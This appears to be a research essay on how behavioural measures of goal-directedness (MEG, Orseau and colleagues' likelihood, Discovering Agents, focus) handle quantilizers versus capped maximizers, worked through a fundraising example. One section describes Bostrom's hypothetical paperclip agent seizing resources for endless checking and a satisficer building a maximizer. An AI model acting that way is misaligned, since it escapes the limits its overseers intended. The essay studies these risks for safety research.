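Suppose the parent now runs 20 fundraisers, choosing from the same 100 plans each time, and uses each of the ten best plans twice. As before, only those ten reach £2,000, and each raises a different amount. An observer can score these 20 choices with the likelihood that Orseau and colleagues use, which averages over every possible error rate ε.

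| Explanation | Log-likelihood in nats |
|---|---|
| Chance, with every plan equally likely | −92.1 |
| Maximizes U, unknown error rate | −91.0 |
| Device with one context | −87.0 |
| Maximizes min(U, 2,000), unknown error rate | −49.1 |
| Maximizes min(U, 2,000) without errors | −46.1 |
| Quantilizer for U with q = 0.1 | −46.1 |

If the goal is U, only one plan is best, and the parent took it twice. The other 18 choices are errors, and the observer has to guess each one from among 99 wrong plans, which takes 18 ln 99 = 82.7 nats. Guessing how many choices were right adds ln 21 = 3.0, and guessing which two were right adds ln 190 = 5.2, for a total of 91.0 nats.

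If the goal is min(U, 2,000), all 20 choices are correct. Each choice picks one of ten plans that tie for best, so encoding which plans were chosen takes 20 ln 10 = 46.1 nats, plus 3.0 nats because the error rate is unknown.

The device has no information about money. It gets the same list every time, so it has a single context, and it updates its probabilities only from how often each plan has come up. After n choices, it gives a plan that has come up k times a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 100). Multiplying these probabilities over the 20 choices gives 2¹⁰ × 99!/119!, whose natural logarithm is −87.0.

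An observer who considers only U and the device will therefore favour the device by 57 to 1, even though the parent has chosen one of the ten most profitable plans every time. If the observer assumes the parent is an agent anyway, the estimated error rate is 19/22, or 86 per cent. If the observer adds the capped goal to the goal class, with the same weight as U, the same choices give odds of about ten million billion to one in favour of an agent, and the estimated error rate for the capped goal is 1/22.

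A stronger version of the device also scores below the capped goal with an unknown error rate. It chooses evenly from a fixed list of ten plans, with every such list equally probable beforehand, and it scores −76.5, which is 27 nats lower. Its score is lower because the prior probability is spread over about 17 trillion possible lists, whereas the capped goal specifies the right list with a single number.

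The observer doesn't need to know the cap in advance either. Suppose the observer gives equal weight to 100 candidate caps, one at the value of each plan. The mixture of these capped goals scores −53.5, only 4.4 nats worse than the right cap alone. After the 20 choices, the observer gives the right cap a probability of 85 per cent.

None of this counts against the quantilizer, which also scores −46.1. But its three-nat lead over the capped goal with an unknown error rate isn't evidence for it, because the observer has assumed that the quantilizer never makes errors while allowing that the maximizer might. If both hypotheses get the same allowance for errors, they tie again.

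### The same parent under MEG

MEG measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy. To calculate it, suppose U is a plan's rank, from 1 for the worst to 100 for the best. The quantilizing parent has an expected rank of 95.5. The most random policy with that average takes the best plan 18 per cent of the time and each lower plan about 18 per cent less often than the one above it. This policy roughly matches the parent's, but it favours the very best plan and goes outside the best ten about 13 per cent of the time, while the parent does neither. MEG is 2.00 nats per choice.

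For the capped goal min(U, 91), the best-fitting model takes each of the top ten plans equally often, as the parent does. The score is ln 100 − ln 10 = 2.30 nats, or ln(1/q). No goal can score higher for this parent, because a model that matches a policy exactly predicts it as well as any model can.

Over 20 choices, the capped goal's lead is 6.1 nats, or about 450 to 1, compared with 41.9 nats under the likelihood of Orseau and colleagues. The ε-greedy planner gives the second-best plan the same probability as the worst, so a quantilizer's near misses are very improbable under it. Near misses are common under the planner in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, so a quantilizer looks like a fairly competent, somewhat noisy maximizer of U.

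The size of the difference in MEG scores also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers for ranking the plans. Squaring the ranks, or replacing them with pounds, keeps the plans in the same order, so the quantilizer doesn't change. But it changes how strongly the model predicts that the parent will favour the top plan, and therefore the score for U.

An observer can still learn something from the two scores together. A parent who always takes the single best plan scores 4.61 for U and 2.30 for the capped goal. The quantilizer scores 2.00 and 2.30, so it clearly isn't a competent maximizer of U. But a maximizer of the capped goal that breaks ties uniformly gets the same scores as the quantilizer.

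### Favourites among the best plans

A uniform base distribution is a convenient special case. If γ reflects what parents ordinarily do, bake sales should have far more weight than sponsored expeditions, and a quantilizer will reproduce this preference. For any two plans a and b in its best fraction,

P(a)/P(b) = γ(a)/γ(b).

A maximizer that breaks ties uniformly takes both plans equally often.

Suppose that the best ten plans together hold a tenth of the base weight, with the bake sale holding half of that and the other nine sharing the rest evenly. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 holds a bake sale half the time and takes each of the others one time in 18. The uniform maximizer takes each of the ten one time in ten. The average evidence per choice, if the parent really is the quantilizer, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

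D = Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/(1/10)] = 0.74 bits.

However, the observer has to describe γ, which takes K more bits than describing the capped goal and its uniform tie-breaking rule. A simplicity prior therefore gives the quantilizer initial odds of 2^(−K) to 1. Each choice adds D bits to the log-odds on average, so the expected log-odds after n choices are nD − K, which reaches zero, or even odds, after about K/D choices.

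| Weights within the best ten | D in bits | Choices needed to recover 30 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One plan has half, nine share the rest | 0.74 | about 41 |
| Five plans have 11% each, five have 9% each | 0.0072 | about 4,150 |
| All equal | 0 | never |

These figures are averages. In the first row, the break-even point could easily fall 14 choices earlier or later, depending on how often the bake sale comes up. The observer needs another 10 bits, or about 14 more choices, to reach odds of a thousand to one.

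Orseau and colleagues remark that an observer's prior bias quickly vanishes with evidence, and they are right whenever D is above zero. A different reference machine might add 10,000 bits to K. In the first row of the table, the observer would then need another 13,600 fundraisers, but would eventually reach the same answer. When D is zero, more evidence does not reduce the bias.

K may also be much smaller than it looks. An observer who has watched hundreds of other parents has a good estimate of γ and doesn't have to describe it from scratch. The extra description is then little more than "the usual frequencies". If that takes 5 bits, seven fundraisers are enough to offset it. Checking whether the parent's favourites match everyone else's is probably the easiest test of quantilizing that uses only frequencies.

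### When reaching the cap is uncertain

The proof that the two policies match also assumed that outcomes are known. A maximizer of a capped goal is indifferent between plans only if they are equally good at reaching the cap, and in practice they almost never are. The maximizer therefore accepts the county-wide campaign, and would still accept it if the campaign raised the chance of success only from 0.9990 to 0.9991.

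Nick Bostrom's best-known example of this, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an artificial superintelligence told to make paperclips. If told to make as many as possible, it would turn everything within reach into paperclips. Bostrom argues that even if it were told to make exactly one million, it might never be certain that it had made them, since it could have miscounted or have false memories. It might therefore always expect more utility from continuing to check than from stopping.

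Suppose an agent that maximizes paperclips up to a cap of a million has made them all, and puts the chance that it has failed at one in a million. If failure counts for nothing, its expected utility is 999,999. A recount that cuts the risk to one in ten million adds 0.9, and another equally good recount adds 0.09. *A Little Puzzle about Termination* notes that the benefits of testing diminish steeply. But they stay positive, so the agent keeps testing, and acquiring resources for more tests, until some other action offers more expected utility. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, asks how to request just ten paperclips without the agent devoting the universe to a slightly better chance of success. Lowering the cap doesn't help, because the agent's extra effort goes into making sure it has reached the cap.

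A quantilizer would be unlikely to behave this way. If γ describes what factory managers do once they have filled an order, most of its weight is on counting once or twice and shipping the goods. A plan to convert the planet into counting machinery might have a probability of one in a billion under γ. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer would choose that plan with a probability of at most one in a hundred million, however much it would improve the count. MIRI similarly argues that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to pass a threshold, but that a quantilizer will avoid doing so if the move is very improbable under γ.

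An observer can learn a lot from one such opportunity. Suppose the county-wide campaign has a base weight of one in a thousand, and a maximizer of the capped goal would mistakenly fail to run it five per cent of the time. Seeing the parent run the campaign then favours the maximizer by at least 95 to 1, while seeing the parent decline favours the quantilizer by about 20 to 1.

Uncertainty also changes the score of the 20 fundraisers. Suppose the same ten plans still rank highest by expected sum raised, but each has a slightly different chance of reaching £2,000. Then only one plan is optimal for the capped goal. The parent chose each of the ten plans twice, so if the optimal plan is one of them, the other 18 choices become errors and the capped goal's log-likelihood falls from −49.1 to −91.0, the same as U's. The quantilizer's log-likelihood stays at −46.1.

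MEG barely changes when the best plans are no longer exactly tied. Suppose the ten best plans reach £2,000 with probabilities from 0.954 to 0.999, in steps of 0.005. The other ninety reach it half the time, and any plan that falls short raises nothing. The quantilizer's score for the capped goal is then 2.27 nats, compared with 2.30 when the plans tied exactly. Choosing the tenth-best plan instead of the best loses £90 in expectation, but the noisy planner treats the two as nearly tied when most of the alternatives lose about £1,000. An observer who allows for this kind of noise loses most of the evidence that uncertainty about the cap would otherwise provide.

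### Restoring the tie

Finding one of these differences rules out only a maximizer of min(U, t) that breaks ties uniformly. A maximizer could instead break ties in proportion to γ, choosing each of the best plans with probability γ(a) divided by their total weight under γ. If this weight is q, the probability is γ(a)/q, so the maximizer matches the quantilizer for every base distribution when outcomes are known. Both hypotheses then have to describe γ, so the K bits no longer separate them.

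A parent who cares only about raising £2,000, and picks whichever adequate plan comes to mind, is maximizing a capped goal but will mostly hold bake sales, because most parents do. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model. For example, a machine could draw plans from a model of what parents do until it finds one that is good enough, which takes ten draws on average if q = 0.1. This machine could equally well be a quantilizer or a capped maximizer with ordinary habits.

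Orseau and colleagues' planner and the one used in MEG both split ties evenly, so neither allows for habits. But the observer can put the habits into the goal, much as the reward ln π does, by giving each of the best ten plans a utility of ln γ(a) and the other ninety an enormous penalty. For the parent who holds a bake sale half the time, this goal scores 2.81 nats, against 2.30 for the plain cap. The difference is the same 0.74 bits of evidence as before, but it now supports a maximizer.

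Leaving actions out of the goal doesn't necessarily prevent this. If every plan raises a different known sum, the sum identifies the plan. If we may attribute any utility function of the sum raised, we can then say that the parent especially likes raising £2,400, the amount the bake sale makes, which is an absurd goal but one that concerns only money.

When a plan might not reach the cap, a different fix is needed, which is to cap the expected utility instead of the utility itself. The satisficer in *Is there a trick to write a utility satisficer as a utility maximizer?* does this by using min(E[U], t), whereas a maximizer of a capped goal uses E[min(U, t)], which caps the utility before averaging. With the cap on the expectation, all plans with an expected sum of at least £2,000 are again equally good, however reliable they are. This restores the tie with a uniform quantilizer, provided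 the threshold t equals the expected utility of the lowest-ranked plan in the best fraction.

*A Little Puzzle about Termination* considers a similar repair, redefining the goal as achieving G with probability p, but doubts that it works, because the machine could never be certain of having reached probability p. The objection holds if p is a true probability. If p is the machine's own current estimate, the machine can check the number it has already calculated and stop. But it then no longer maximizes the expected value of any utility function over outcomes, so an observer who considers only such functions will never identify it.

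An observer who wants to explain the parent's choice by ordinary expected utility can subtract a penalty for effort from the goal. Suppose the penalty is exactly £90 higher for the most reliable of the ten plans than for the least reliable, and the penalties for the other eight fall in between, so that each plan's extra effort offsets its extra reliability. The ten plans then tie for min(U, 2,000) minus effort. In general, such a tie takes nine separately chosen numbers of about 6.5 bits each, or nearly 60 bits in total. Since this goal makes the same predictions as quantilizing, no later choice from these plans can make up for those bits. Here, for once, a simplicity prior would count heavily against the maximizer.

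A simpler goal, however, is for the parent to want only to have chosen a plan from the top tenth, ranked by expected sum raised. Any plan in the top tenth satisfies this desire completely and with certainty, because the desire is about the choice and not its result. A full maximizer of this goal that breaks ties by γ has the same policy as the quantilizer, whether or not outcomes are certain, except that it may treat an action on the boundary slightly differently. Its description is only a little longer than the quantilizer's, since both have to specify U, q and γ. If the quantilizer draws its plans with a pseudo-random number generator, an even more contrived goal makes its exact sequence of choices the only optimal one, as with any deterministic system.

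An observer can exclude the simpler goal only by ruling out goals about the system's own choices before looking at the data. That rule is reasonable for paperclip factories but less obviously right for parents choosing a fundraiser, since some of them may well want only to have picked a respectable one.

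## Whether the measures prefer maximizer explanations

A patient observer can describe almost any system as a maximizer. The forum post *Goal-directedness* describes a hypothetical chess program called Shallow Green, which distinguishes between its two knights although the rules treat them as interchangeable. It has some winning endgames stored in memory, but it may fail to recognize one of them, and lose, because the wrong knight is on the board. Someone who watched many of its games might decide that it is an expert at a slightly different game, in which the identity of a knight matters and this failure is not a mistake.

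The existence of such descriptions doesn't show that a measure will favour them. The argument that it will has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The observer reports whichever hypothesis fits the behaviour best.
2. Every agent hypothesis describes a maximizer, perhaps a noisy one.
3. The goals on offer include narrow and capped ones.
4. So if a system pursues a goal mildly, the observer reports that it fully pursues a lesser goal.

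The conclusion follows if some lesser goal fits the behavior better than noisy pursuit of the real one. But the measures differ in how many premises they satisfy.

| Measure | What the observer reports | How the agents choose | Goals allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG with an unknown goal | The score of the best-fitting goal | Noisily, favouring better options | Any function of the target variables |
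| Orseau and colleagues' grid test | The odds of an agent over a device | ε-greedily | Reaching one of four balloons |
| McGregor and colleagues' framework | Every description that fits | Perfectly | Any way of succeeding at least once |
| Armstrong and Mindermann's simplicity prior | The most probable pairs | By any planner | Any reward function |

Only MEG meets all three. McGregor and colleagues don't rank their descriptions, but their framework only lets an observer describe maximizers.

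### The nearest part of a wide goal

The most direct evidence comes from the second CliffWorld experiment in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which made the goal easier to reach. Normally the only goal square is the top right corner. MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal to k squares along the top row and k squares down the last column, so k = 4 gives seven goal squares. They scored an optimal policy for each version twice, once for the reward it was optimal for and once for the best utility function their search could find.

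| k | Actual reward | Best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

All four policies are optimal, but the score for the actual reward is 43 to 56 per cent lower with the wider goals than with a single goal square. The score for the best goal found stays about the same. Plots of where the agent spends its time show that it consistently heads for the same few nearest goal squares, even when seven are available, which may explain these results. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the agent looks strongly directed towards a narrower goal that rewards only those squares. Fewer policies do well on the narrower goal, so doing well on it is better evidence of deliberate optimization.

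The gap arises when several moves are equally good. A model policy that earns as much as an optimal policy must be optimal too, so it can differ from the agent only in how it chooses among those moves. The maximum-entropy model spreads its choices over all of them, whereas the agent regularly chooses particular ones. The wide goal doesn't explain this pattern, but under the narrow goal the agent must follow it to be optimal.

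The same would happen to a parent who is content with any plan that raises £2,000 but always holds a bake sale. If ten of the 100 plans raise £2,000, the parent scores ln 100 − ln 10 = 2.30 nats for the capped goal and ln 100 = 4.61 nats for the goal of holding a bake sale.

Easier goals tend to score lower, but there is an exception in the first column, where the score rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when k goes from 3 to 4. The paper doesn't discuss this. The rise can't be noise from the search, because there is no search when the utility function is known. Each score depends on how many equally good moves the policy has in the squares it visits, and a new goal square might remove some of those ties by making one route strictly better.

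None of these policies is a mild optimizer, so the experiment bears on mildness only indirectly. The best-scoring goal here is also more demanding than the real one, whereas the capped goal in the argument is less demanding than the U it replaces. In both cases, though, the best-scoring goal makes the behaviour look flawless. The ε-greedy policies in the other CliffWorld experiment are a closer parallel, because they did worse on the actual reward than they could have, and the search still found goals that scored higher.

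### Would averaging help?

Rejecting the first premise and spreading belief over many goals, as Bayesians do, instead of reporting the best one makes only a limited difference. With k = 4, the narrower goal leads the actual reward by an average of 16.5 nats (about 24 bits) per episode. This is evidence of about 15 million to one against the reward for which the policy was optimal. If MacDermott and colleagues are right about what the narrower goal is, an observer needs at most 7 bits to specify it by listing which of the seven squares count. The evidence from less than one typical episode would therefore outweigh any advantage a simplicity prior gives the wide goal.

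Averaging is more useful when hypotheses tie. MEG takes a maximum, which is the same whether one goal attains it or fifty do. If a Bayesian gives equal weight to a quantilizer and a capped maximizer, and both predict the same choices, the odds stay even, which shows that the data do not distinguish between them. But this works only if the quantilizer is among the hypotheses.

### Planners that stop early

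The second premise has a precedent in *True Believers*, where Dennett (1981) applies the intentional stance by starting with perfect rationality and revising downward as circumstances dictate. *Goal-directedness* turns this into a rule for counting bits. It builds an explanation in layers (the agent's picture of the world, its goal, its knowledge and its reasoning) and, for the constraints on the agent, counts only the bits that describe a departure from the ideal. Maximizing therefore adds no bits, while describing a quantilizer takes extra bits for its fraction q and the instruction to sample. The cap in min(U, 2,000) also takes bits to describe, so the rule doesn't always favour the maximizer, but the observer still treats mildness as a defect from the start.

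*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) allows for imperfect planners by inferring both a reward function and a limit on how much an agent can compute. Its opening example has three recorded routes through a maze with two goals, and assumes that the goals have different rewards. No optimal policy produces all three routes, whatever those rewards are, but a planner that looks only a limited number of positions ahead does. A constant reward would still make every route optimal, so the example doesn't contradict rationalizability.

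*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models an agent that searches for a while, follows whatever partial plan it has found and then searches again. An observer who expects this can infer a goal from routes a perfect planner would never take, such as one that doubles back or even one that ends in irreversible failure. In a comment on another forum post, one of the paper's authors explained that the model separates how good the agent's search is from how much it searches, and described these roughly as competence and effort.

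A maximizer that puts little effort into planning can still take extreme actions that a mild optimizer would avoid. Suppose a parent who wants as much money as possible thinks for only five minutes. If the county-wide campaign happens to come to mind, this parent will run it. A quantilizing parent almost certainly won't, even after a week of thought, because few parents ever do such a thing. An observer who wants to recognize quantilizers therefore has to add them to the candidate explanations, because low-effort planners are not a substitute.

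Adding mild planners to the observer's options removes the bias but creates an ambiguity. For the parent who draws from the best ten of 100 plans, quantilizing U and maximizing min(U, 2,000) predict the same choices, and these are two of the many compatible pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. *Goal-directedness* identifies the same difficulty in a different way. The more precisely an observer describes how an agent picks its moves, the less the goal explains. Nothing formally ties a description of the agent's rules of thumb to the goal it supposedly has, so the description can end up replacing the goal.

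The post goes on to conjecture that an observer can get a near-perfect fit by making any single layer complicated enough while keeping the others simple. The fundraising parent shows how this might work:

- The parent wants only £2,000.
- The parent wants as much as possible but believes that all ten plans would raise the same amount.
- The parent wants as much as possible but knows only which plans would pass £2,000, and not by how much.
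- The parent wants as much as possible but can only sort plans into tenths.

Each of these parents chooses at random from the same ten plans. The conjecture is informal and only partly proved. The part about goals is Shah's construction, and the part about reasoning is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's result. But this example is enough to show that a mild planner would be one of many explanations for the same behavior, several of which are maximizers with some added assumption that accounts for the random choice.

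### Fewer goals to choose from

Leaving lesser goals out of the allowed set also stops an observer from finding them. If U is the only goal allowed, the observer can't report that the parent maximizes min(U, 2,000).

With only U in the goal class, the likelihood of Orseau and colleagues rates the parent who used each of the ten best plans twice as more like a device than an agent. MEG penalizes near misses less, but it still describes the parent as a noisy maximizer, with a score of 2.00 nats out of a possible 4.61. Neither description captures the fact that the parent never picked a plan outside the top ten.

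An observer can also leave out the right variable, so MacDermott and colleagues advise reading a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not proof that the system has none. By the same reasoning, a system that scores low on a short list of goals may be a mild optimizer, or it may be maximizing a goal that isn't on the list.

### Mild, or just bad at it

A low score for a known goal rules out a competent maximizer of that goal, but not an incompetent one. If an observer knows that the parent wants U, and the parent scores 2.00 when a maximizer would score 4.61, the parent may be either mild or incompetent.

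Suppose a second parent tries to pick the most profitable plan and succeeds ten times out of eleven. The other time, this parent picks at random from all 100 plans. If the plans are ranked from 1 to 100, with 100 the most profitable, this parent's average rank is 95.5, the same as the quantilizing parent's. MEG for a known utility function depends only on expected utility, so both parents score 2.00.

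These two are easy to tell apart by looking further. The muddled parent takes the single best plan 91 per cent of the time, and the goal of taking that plan scores 3.89 nats, while no goal scores above 2.30 nats for the quantilizer. But a third parent wants as much money as possible and can't tell the plans in the top tenth apart, so this parent picks one of those ten at random, as the quantilizer does. We can therefore never tell from their choices among these plans which parent is declining to push harder and which doesn't know how.

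*Goal-directedness* responds to the worry that goals and competence get mixed up. Its main example is a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. If an observer scores goals by how well the wasp achieves them, "wants to end up in the trap" beats "wants sugar". The post fixes this by attributing to the wasp a false belief that it can get out again. The wasp then flies in for the sugar, and the observer no longer has to suppose that it wants to drown.

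The post also suggests that a chess player who usually loses might look like one who is trying to lose, but this depends on the measure. MEG compares a player with one who moves at random and loses even more often, so a weak player still counts as trying to win. The score can be tiny, though. Suppose random moves would win one game in a billion, the opponent's replies are predictable and every turn offers the same number of moves. A program that wins half its games then scores 9.7 nats per game for the goal of winning. If the same program tries just as hard against a much stronger opponent and wins one game in a hundred, it scores 0.15.

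Shimi (2020), in *Focus*, makes this point with two of DeepMind's programs. AlphaGo would consistently lose to AlphaZero, but it seems odd to say that AlphaGo would therefore stop being directed towards winning. He proposes to measure *focus*, which is high if a policy is close to any of the policies that reinforcement learning produces while training on a goal. These include poor policies from partway through training, so a weak player can be fully focused on winning.

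The difficulty is deciding how little training is enough. If no training is enough, any policy can serve as the starting point, so every policy is maximally focused on every goal. Shimi suggested requiring that training update the value of every state at least once. A commenter replied that a program that had visited every position in Go would be extremely capable, and Shimi dropped the condition without finding a better one. Under this approach, a quantilizer might score well for U because it resembles a policy that was still learning. The observer would then no longer call it a maximizer of a lesser goal, but still couldn't tell whether it was mild or half-trained.

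The same confusion affects work on language models. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list capability first among the problems with behavioural measures, because a system that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability to achieve it. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move through text grids one step at a time. They showed it the whole grid, partly because language models, including the frontier models they tried, did so badly with a partial view that weak ability was hard to separate from a weak goal. Even with the full view, the model chose the best move less often as the grids grew and the walls became denser.

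One of their variations shows why an observer should check errors for a pattern before calling them noise. The grid contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of them, and three-quarters of its wrong moves went towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. A noisy maximizer of the stated goal would not favour the key, and mildness gives no reason to walk towards a useless object either. Some researchers try to correct for ability by estimating what a system can do and then measuring how much of that ability it uses, but a pattern in the mistakes is informative even without this correction.

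### How finely a goal can be specified

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a more general objection that would apply even if every agent were perfectly competent. They describe a goal as a list of propositions that the agent wants to make true, and ask how one could tell a goal with n propositions from the same goal with one more. For example, does the mouse want this piece of cheese or any cheese? Would it still run if it couldn't eat the cheese until tomorrow? If it wants to obtain cheese, would legal rights to some cheese be enough? They argue that no measure can settle such questions in general unless someone first defines the goals precisely, and that precise definitions are impractical outside toy examples.

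A similar question arises with a cap. "Raise at least £3,000" is one such refinement of "raise at least £2,000", and a parent who always raises £5,000 satisfies both.

The measures differ in whether they favour narrower or broader goals. In CliffWorld, MEG favoured a narrower goal over the real one. According to Shimi, focus favours broader goals, because enlarging the set of states that count as success can never lower it. A commenter objected that a system which only fetches bananas would be maximally focused on the goal "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". Shimi's answer was to give large sets less weight because they are trivial goals. If two reasonable measures disagree in this way about the same agent's goal, that seems to support Rajcic and Søgaard.

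But the claim about focus is doubtful. A robot that walks past one charging dock to reach another isn't taking the best route if its goal is to reach either dock, so its behaviour is evidence against that broader goal.

Another comment on *Focus* shows that telling two agents apart can depend heavily on which situations are counted. In its example, agents move along a row of numbered squares, say a million of them, and on any square an agent can either step forward or return to the start. One agent earns a reward on square 5 and another on square 6. Their policies differ only on square 5, where the first agent turns back and the second goes on, so a distance that counts every square equally can hardly separate them. Yet anyone who watches the agents run can tell them apart within one lap. A measure like MEG, which averages over the situations an agent reaches, would also separate them easily.

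Rajcic and Søgaard could accept all this, because their conclusion is about what the measures measure. They say that if several interpretations of a system predict it equally well, anyone who follows Dennett has given up on objective measurement. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and anyone who looks for intentional behaviour will always find some. They are still willing to treat the measures as heuristics, as long as researchers state their modelling assumptions prominently and keep to settings where those assumptions are appropriate.

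### An objective fact about fit

The best reply is that the scores do describe fit, but this does not make them subjective. Dennett considered the suggestion that having beliefs is in the eye of the beholder. He answered that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but the facts about its success or failure "are perfectly objective". If two rival interpretations of a person are equally good, and better than any other, their tie is a fact about the person.

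Some intentional descriptions fail this test. We can describe a lectern as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilized world, but this description, like that of the falling stone, predicts nothing we didn't already know.

Dennett's treatment of the thermostat partly answers the question of how finely to specify a goal. A simple thermostat could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to temperature. Suppose it can also detect people shivering, infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, buy fuel from the cheapest dealer and check the windows for draughts. Each addition rules out some of the other jobs it might have been doing, until in practice only one interpretation is left. The parent's case is similar. Dozens of goals fit a single bake sale, but far fewer fit a parent who has turned down a dull plan worth £1,900, accepted one worth £2,100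 and shown no interest in one worth £9,000.

Sometimes there may be no further detail to find. Dennett imagines ordering baked beans and being asked how many. Speaking often forces people to name something more specific than what would have satisfied them, and they then want exactly what they named. A parent might vaguely hope to raise a good sum for the school trip. If the head teacher presses for a figure, the parent may say £2,000 and work towards that from then on. Before the question, there may have been no fact about where the cap on the parent's goal was, or whether there was one.

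This reply supports the scores better than it supports the label "maximizer". Two observers who agree on the variables, the environment and the list of hypotheses will agree that the narrower goal in CliffWorld outscores the actual reward by 16.5 nats. They can correctly conclude that the agent reliably heads for the nearest squares. But if every hypothesis on their list is a maximizer, they will report a maximizer whatever the agent does. To claim more, they would have to score the mild planners as well and publish the ties. They would also have to test what the agent does when the nearest goal squares are removed, because an agent with the wide goal would head for the remaining squares, while an agent with the narrow goal would have no reason to.

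## Evidence from changed environments and from inside the system

An observer who removes the nearest goal squares learns what the agent does when its usual moves no longer lead where they did. No record of the agent's ordinary behaviour, however long, contains that information. An observer can also learn more than the record shows by separately measuring what a system can do or by examining its internal workings.

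### A mouse on ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the flow, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if somebody widened the pipe.

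In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability p = 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30.

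Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese, so that q = 0.1. Choosing right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will choose left. It will also choose left if q stays at 0.9 but p falls to 0.25, because it then usually slips to the other side, so choosing left is the best way to end up on the right. If both numbers change, choosing right is best again. A mouse that chooses right out of habit does so in all four cases.

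The mouse must be able to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore separate *object-level variables*, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese, from *mechanism variables*, which determine how each object-level variable gets its value. Here p, q and the mouse's decision rule are mechanisms. If the mouse plays the same game many times, changing a mechanism means changing it in every round, which gives the mouse time to adapt. An object-level change affects only one round, and the mouse can't prepare for it.

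The observer varies one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and records whether the mouse's decision rule changes. Cutting a connection shows what the mouse cares about. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it also stops responding to the cheese's location, so it had been choosing for the consequences. An algorithm uses these results to label the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its utility.

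Cutting the connection between two goals can also distinguish them when MEG can't. Under MEG, a parent who raises money only to pay for a school trip scores at least as high for pursuing money as for pursuing the trip. If the school promises that the trip will go ahead whatever happens, a parent who wanted only the trip will stop caring how much each plan raises, while one who wanted the money itself will carry on as before.

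This test gives some surprising results. If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Likewise, a policy that researchers have trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is an agent only together with its training process, because an observer would have to train it again in the changed environment to see it adapt.

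### Which variables count as mechanisms

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. In its example, a mouse sees where the cheese is and then moves. We can treat the cheese's location as an ordinary variable that the mouse observes, or as a mechanism that determines what turning right achieves. The causes and effects are essentially the same either way, but Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only under the second description.

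The objection applies to thermostats too. Suppose a thermostat has a summer setting that connects it to a cooler and reverses its rule. If the setting is just another input, the thermostat follows one fixed rule and never adapts. If the setting belongs to the mechanism that determines what the thermostat's signal does, the same device adapts when the effects of its actions change, so it counts as an agent.

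Defining a mechanism as whatever stays fixed across repeated rounds unless the experimenter changes it removes some of this arbitrariness, but the observer still decides what counts as a round. MacDermott and colleagues avoid that decision by not using mechanism variables. Their measure, MEG, gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no. However, it covers only the situations that a system's own behaviour leads to, so they give up the interventions.

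Kenton and colleagues accept that their labels depend on which variables the observer includes. If the observer includes the money but leaves out the school trip, the algorithm labels the money as what the parent ultimately wants.

### Doubling every sum

A quantilizer and a maximizer of a capped goal both count as agents under this definition. If the bake sale and the worst of the 100 fundraising plans swapped takings, either parent would drop the bake sale. The proof that the algorithm identifies agents correctly assumes that every agent maximizes expected utility, whatever the observer changes, and breaks ties by a fixed order of preference. A quantilizer doesn't maximize expected utility. The algorithm may still detect that it adapts, but the resulting model treats every decision-maker as a maximizer.

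The experiments are more useful than the verdict, because the two parents adapt differently. The best ten plans raise between £2,000 and £9,000, and the other ninety raise less than £2,000. Suppose twenty of those ninety raise at least £1,000, and a donor now promises to double whatever the parent raises. The ranking of the plans doesn't change, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps choosing from the same ten. For a maximizer of min(U, 2,000), thirty plans now reach the cap, so if it breaks ties evenly, two choices in three will come from outside the original ten.

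Before the doubling, an observer could not have told these two parents apart from any number of choices. Afterwards, a single choice from outside the old ten rules out an error-free quantilizer, and five choices in a row from within the old ten favour the quantilizer by 243 (3⁵) to one. No single cap fits the quantilizing parent's choices both before and after the doubling, although an observer could still describe the later choices as maximizing min(U, 4,000).

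The doubling rules out fixed caps, the most natural alternative to mildness, but it doesn't rule out every maximizer. A parent who wants only to have chosen a plan from the top tenth also keeps to the same ten plans, because that goal depends on the ranking. None of Kenton and colleagues' worked examples is a mild optimizer. They include a content recommender, a learning system in which one part chooses actions on the advice of another, and a learning system whose actions a human can override.

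### What a model could have done

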